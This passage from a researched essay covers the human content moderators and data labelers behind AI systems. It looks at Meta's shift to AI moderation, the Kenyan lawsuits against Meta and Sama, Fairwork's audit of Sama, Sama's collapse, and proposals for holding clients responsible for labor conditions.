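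By June, Meta said that AI was doing half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). That headline overstates the plan, which was for AI to take over more than 90 percent of the review *workload* for specific formats by the end of the year. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) reports this target, citing the Financial Times. The staff cuts are still severe. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report in which an employee spoke of "skeleton teams", some of them reduced by half or two-thirds.

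Labelers have lost work too. According to RMIT, Meta ended a large contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without jobs. This is harder to reconcile with Roberts's claim than the moderation cuts are, because AI was supposed to be increasing the number of labelers.

Some of the jobs cut in Europe have moved elsewhere, so a layoff there does not always mean that AI replaced the worker. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reported that TikTok and Meta were relocating part of the work after cutting hundreds of jobs in Ireland and Spain. In Dublin, TikTok referred to "business partnerships", which may mean more outsourcing.

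People also still review a good deal of content. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them with automated detection. The rest would be up to 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day, not counting videos that a person checked and left online.

Meta and its staff disagree about how well the replacement works. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Employees said the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Both accounts could be true, since an average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse. Meta's statement doesn't include the languages it tested or the underlying error rates.

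The industry figures who told Roberts that AI would take over moderation now look more early than wrong. She was right that building such systems would create new human work, but the evidence does not support the word "exponential", and by 2026 some of that work was disappearing too. Later in 2023, she made a more careful prediction. She told Fung (2023), in *The “Lie Factory”*, that AI was more likely to devalue work than to make jobs irrelevant, because a company can hold down wages by pointing to a machine that does a passable job. That prediction is compatible with a shrinking workforce. It also concerns the terms offered to workers who stay, which layoff figures do not measure.

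### What users do not know

Roberts's point about secrecy has gained support. The contractors in Cox's report can see whole conversations, sometimes with a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user and where that person may live. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal details, but the company acknowledged that the filter misses some. Some users had asked the chatbot to keep what they wrote private. A person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagined "some contractor somewhere" analyzing them.

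People who do not know about the reviewers cannot take them into account when deciding what to type. They also cannot know that reviewers reward warmth as well as accuracy, which is a reason not to assume that a friendly answer is reliable. The privacy risk falls on the user, whereas Roberts was mainly worried about the worker. Even when users know that people trained a chatbot, someone still has to test it to find out how often it is wrong.

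Roberts tested ChatGPT by asking it for an annotated bibliography in her own field. It gave her about ten entries. The first was a colleague's real book, but others were invented, with real journal titles and page numbers. She told Fung that the chatbot was "a big lie factory", and on Marketplace she called it a "stochastic parrot", a term from Emily Bender and colleagues for a system that imitates language without understanding it. She was judging the chatbots of 2023, and later models are far more capable.

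Roberts's argument about labor does not depend on whether ChatGPT merely parroted its training text. The evidence of what Sama's labelers earned and read comes from payslips, contracts and workers' testimony, and it holds however capable the model is. Capability does matter to her statement that the process "always starts and ends" with people. A model that can label text or rate answers well enough could replace some of the workers, and several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs in 2026 for letting AI do their rating. Fewer people might then have to read descriptions of abuse for a living, but that would not improve the pay of those who already have.

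## Labor protections and transparency: what Roberts asks for and what has been tried

Roberts's most specific proposals predate ChatGPT and concern content moderators. When she spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations after her book came out in 2019, an audience member asked how she would improve moderation. She talked about working conditions and said she relied on moderators' own ideas because they had thought about the problem so much.

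### What Roberts has proposed

Moderators always asked first for more pay, which Roberts took as a request for companies to value the work more. Facebook had recently promised moderators at its American contractors at least $15 an hour, but she pointed out that this did nothing for moderators abroad. She also listed better benefits, and said that secrecy made the psychological strain harder to bear.

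Some companies had brought in therapists, but a moderator who wanted to see one had to leave the queue and walk past the boss and coworkers, who could then tell that the moderator was struggling. Roberts reported that some moderators therefore wanted the sessions to be mandatory for everyone.

Roberts also suggested software that would let moderators skip a category of material on a bad day, mute the sound, or see an image blurred or in black and white until they needed a closer look. Some already squinted at the screen to see less detail. Most of these tools would also help people who label images, but blurring wouldn't help someone who has to read a text. Skipping a category would have been difficult on the OpenAI project in Nairobi, where Sama assigned each team to a single kind of abuse.

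Moderators in the Philippines told Roberts that their time for each item had fallen from about 30 seconds to 10 or 12, so they had to review two and a half to three times as many items for the same wage. She said nobody benefited from a ten-second look, but she did not propose a limit.

Another questioner asked what would change if companies paid moderators properly and perhaps employed them directly. Roberts talked about secrecy, quotas and treating moderators as curators, but did not address direct employment. She named labor organizing, regulation and lawsuits among the pressures companies fear, and said companies put moderation where unions are weak, but she did not call for a union.

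The labor rights group Equidem has made more specific demands. In *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025), based on interviews with more than 200 food delivery riders and data workers, it proposes making technology companies jointly accountable with their contractors. It also wants to ban non-disclosure agreements that silence complaints about abuse and to guarantee the right to organize.

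By the fall of 2023, Roberts was talking more about AI products than about the people who label data for them. She told Fung that government could introduce "friction" into the release of AI systems to allow time for evaluation. She also defended the European Union's attempts at regulation, arguing that possible mistakes were no excuse for doing nothing. Fung, not Roberts, compared such safeguards with American drug, food, broadcasting and environmental rules, which require companies to show that they meet a standard. Roberts did not propose a particular agency or test.

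This kind of friction would mainly protect the public. It could even create more disturbing work, because longer testing requires more people to write harmful prompts and read the answers. Workers would still need labor protections.

Roberts came closest to endorsing collective action when she discussed Hollywood, where writers and actors had gone on strike partly over AI. She said theirs was perhaps the first industry to respond this way, and that "they mustn't be the last". She told Marketplace that companies could have chosen any model for this work, but did not say which one she would choose.

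### Organizing

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on contracts for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed Africa's first content moderators' union, with help from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions* describes all of them as moderators. The OpenAI workers had labeled text, so the union grouped text labeling with content moderation, as Roberts had done two months earlier.

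Kenyan labelers also have their own organization, the Data Labelers Association. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends (2026) in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that if Meta employed her directly, it would pay her well and protect her from harm. She said technology companies obey labor laws in countries that take those laws seriously, but that in Kenya "there's nothing to follow". That is too strong, since Kenya has an Employment Act and its courts have ruled against Meta, but her complaint is more convincing if it is about enforcement.

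A clearer example of a pay rise comes from the United States. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva describes workers at the contractor Appen who trained Google's chatbot. After they complained and organized with the Alphabet Workers Union, their pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google ended the contract, which had supplied about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, and moved the work to other suppliers. Google said it wanted greater efficiency, and the timing alone does not prove retaliation. Even without retaliation, workers can lose a raise they won from a contractor when the client moves the work.

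### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

In two lawsuits over Facebook moderation in Nairobi, moderators try to hold the client, Meta, responsible as well. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting. In January 2023, Meta decided to close the moderation center that Sama ran for it. Two months later, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal and alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

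Nothias follows both cases in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. The labor court disagreed. In the second case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's software. In June 2023, the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Facebook to provide them with medical and psychological care.

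Mediation began that August and failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the other side of "buying time", but in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go to trial. Nothias still listed them as ongoing in March 2026, almost four years after Motaung sued. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November Mutemi's organization, The Oversight Lab, was still asking for compensation for data workers. The main rulings so far establish whom the moderators may sue but do not decide whether the companies mistreated them.

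Accounts differ on the $1.6 billion often mentioned in connection with these cases. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* attributes the claim to 187 dismissed moderators, which would be about $8.6 million each. Nothias instead describes 1.6 billion as a restitution fund for victims of online hate, sought in a third lawsuit over Facebook posts during the war in Ethiopia. But he heads that lawsuit with the name of the moderators' case, so he may have mixed up other details as well. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a smaller claim, which works out to 120 million shillings (roughly $930,000) per person.

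One ruling in the Ethiopian case matters to data workers, although the case does not concern working conditions. The High Court found that it could hear the case because Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. A company that moves such work abroad before anyone sues may therefore weaken one argument for suing it in Kenya. Other arguments would remain, because the judge in Motaung's case also relied on Meta's products and advertising revenue in Kenya.

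Labelers might also be able to use the "true employer" reasoning. A woman who trained Meta's AI systems at Sama, whom Arends calls Grace, said she worked entirely in Meta's software and Meta's system recorded even her bathroom breaks. Freelancers on piecework platforms would find this harder to argue because the platforms class them as independent contractors.

### Fairwork's audit of Sama

An audit can be much faster than a lawsuit, but Sama could decide how far to cooperate with Fairwork's. Fairwork (2025) awards up to ten points, two for each of five principles, and gives a point only when it has enough evidence. For the follow-up assessment of Sama, its researchers studied public documents, questioned management and interviewed 32 current and recent workers. Sama refused them access to its sites and did not approve a company-wide survey, so they recruited workers through unions, other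 contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with complaints.

| Principle | 2023 | 2025 | Main reason for lost points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | Sama's living-wage calculation left out food for dependents |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | Casual workers lacked the paid leave and health insurance that others had |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | Sama offered no permanent contracts |
| Management | 0 | 0 | Workers still reported bullying, and Sama had not finished its reforms |
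| Representation | 0 | 0 | Sama recognized no independent workers' body |
| Total | 5 | 3 | |

The lower total does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork gave credit for promises in 2023 but wanted to see them in practice in 2025. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier commitments.

During the second assessment, Sama made or promised 22 more changes. Workers had said that meetings, corrections and wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours, and Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count these as working time. Some of Roberts's moderators wanted mandatory counseling, which would be another burden if it were unpaid. Sama also added work-related mental illness to its injury policy.

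Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by only 2.3 percent, to 30,805 shillings, or about $238. More than three years earlier, agents on the OpenAI project had received about $240 a month, including the bonus for explicit material.

Sama promised in a new policy that workers could join a union without interference. Several workers told Fairwork they were still afraid to speak up, because Sama might not renew their contracts or might leave them without pay between contracts. Sama also promised not to consider past complaints when deciding whether to renew a contract, but Fairwork could not yet tell whether this worked.

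### Which companies supply the work

An auditor has to know who the client is before approaching it. In research published in March 2026, Silva of SOMO, a Dutch center that studies multinational corporations, identified at least 30 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva relied on media reports, union statements and company publications, so the list is probably incomplete. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used for their AI models.

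OpenAI was not among the five companies. The list also can't show where people work or what they have to read. Twenty of the suppliers are headquartered in the United States, but many recruit worldwide. Fairwork had assessed only four of the 30, and all four scored below five out of ten.

Some technology companies also sell access to these suppliers through their cloud services. Silva found that Amazon checks the cybersecurity of the suppliers it recommends and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no indication that it checks their working conditions. Publishing a list of suppliers would tell outsiders whom to ask, but it would meet only part of Roberts's concern about secrecy, because non-disclosure agreements might still prevent workers from answering.

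### The end of Sama

Sama continued to label data for Meta after it gave up moderation (Associated Press, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). On April 16, 2026, Sama announced that Meta was ending that work too. It planned to lay off 1,108 staff in Nairobi, roughly a third of the workforce that Fairwork had counted in Kenya (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the contract (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*).

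Grace, who earned about $230 a month before tax, told Arends that managers blamed the largest of these job losses on a story about users' privacy. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had reported in February that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate footage. Grace said that Meta emptied the labelers' work queues around midnight on the day the story came out, and that Sama began looking for whoever had talked to the journalists. Neither company replied to Arends.

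On November 9, Perrigo reported that Sama was liquidating and had cited lawsuits in its letter to creditors. That is the company's own explanation. Sama may well have lost money and clients through years of litigation, but it had also lost one of its most prominent clients seven months earlier. Without Sama's accounts, outsiders cannot tell how much the lawsuits and the loss of that client each contributed.

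### Who should bear the cost

The argument against pressuring contractors is that workers may lose the jobs they were trying to improve. The 183 moderators lost their jobs after Motaung sued, and some of the work went to Ghana, according to SOMO's *Kenya*. Kenya's president, William Ruto, worried that Sama would move most of its operations to Uganda. A poorly paid labeling job in Nairobi may be better for someone there with no other offer than a well-protected job in another country.

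Ruto's government responded by trying to limit lawsuits. Its Business Laws (Amendment) Bill of 2024 would make outsourcing firms responsible for their employees' claims and stop them from arguing that another company benefited from the work. SOMO concludes that workers could still sue Sama, but not Meta. In December 2024 Ruto told Sama's representatives, "nobody will take you to court again", but the bill does not provide that protection. He also said the law had already changed, although parliament was still considering the bill when Fairwork published its 2025 assessment. Meta has denied lobbying for the bill, and 35 workers have challenged it in court.

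Sama's liquidation shows the weakness of that approach. A failed contractor may have little left to pay employees who win a case against it, and under the bill they could not seek the money from the client. Ngugi reports the Oversight Lab's complaint that outsourcing already "leaves workers chasing a contractor".

Silva and Equidem therefore want the technology companies to share responsibility. These companies set prices and deadlines, and they can usually afford to pay more. On the OpenAI project, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and agents took home at most $1.44 of that. Doubling the $1.44 would have added less than 12 percent to OpenAI's rate, before any extra tax. That increase need not have ended the contract, though Sama might have struggled to pay for it alone.

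If only Kenya made the client responsible, the client could still move the work to Ghana, so the duty would have to apply wherever a company buys the work. Silva suggests writing labor standards into government contracts and using the European Union's rules on checking supply chains, which lawmakers have recently weakened. The International Labour Organization has also been developing binding standards for platform work. Even worldwide rules could not guarantee the number of jobs, since higher labor costs give companies another reason to automate.
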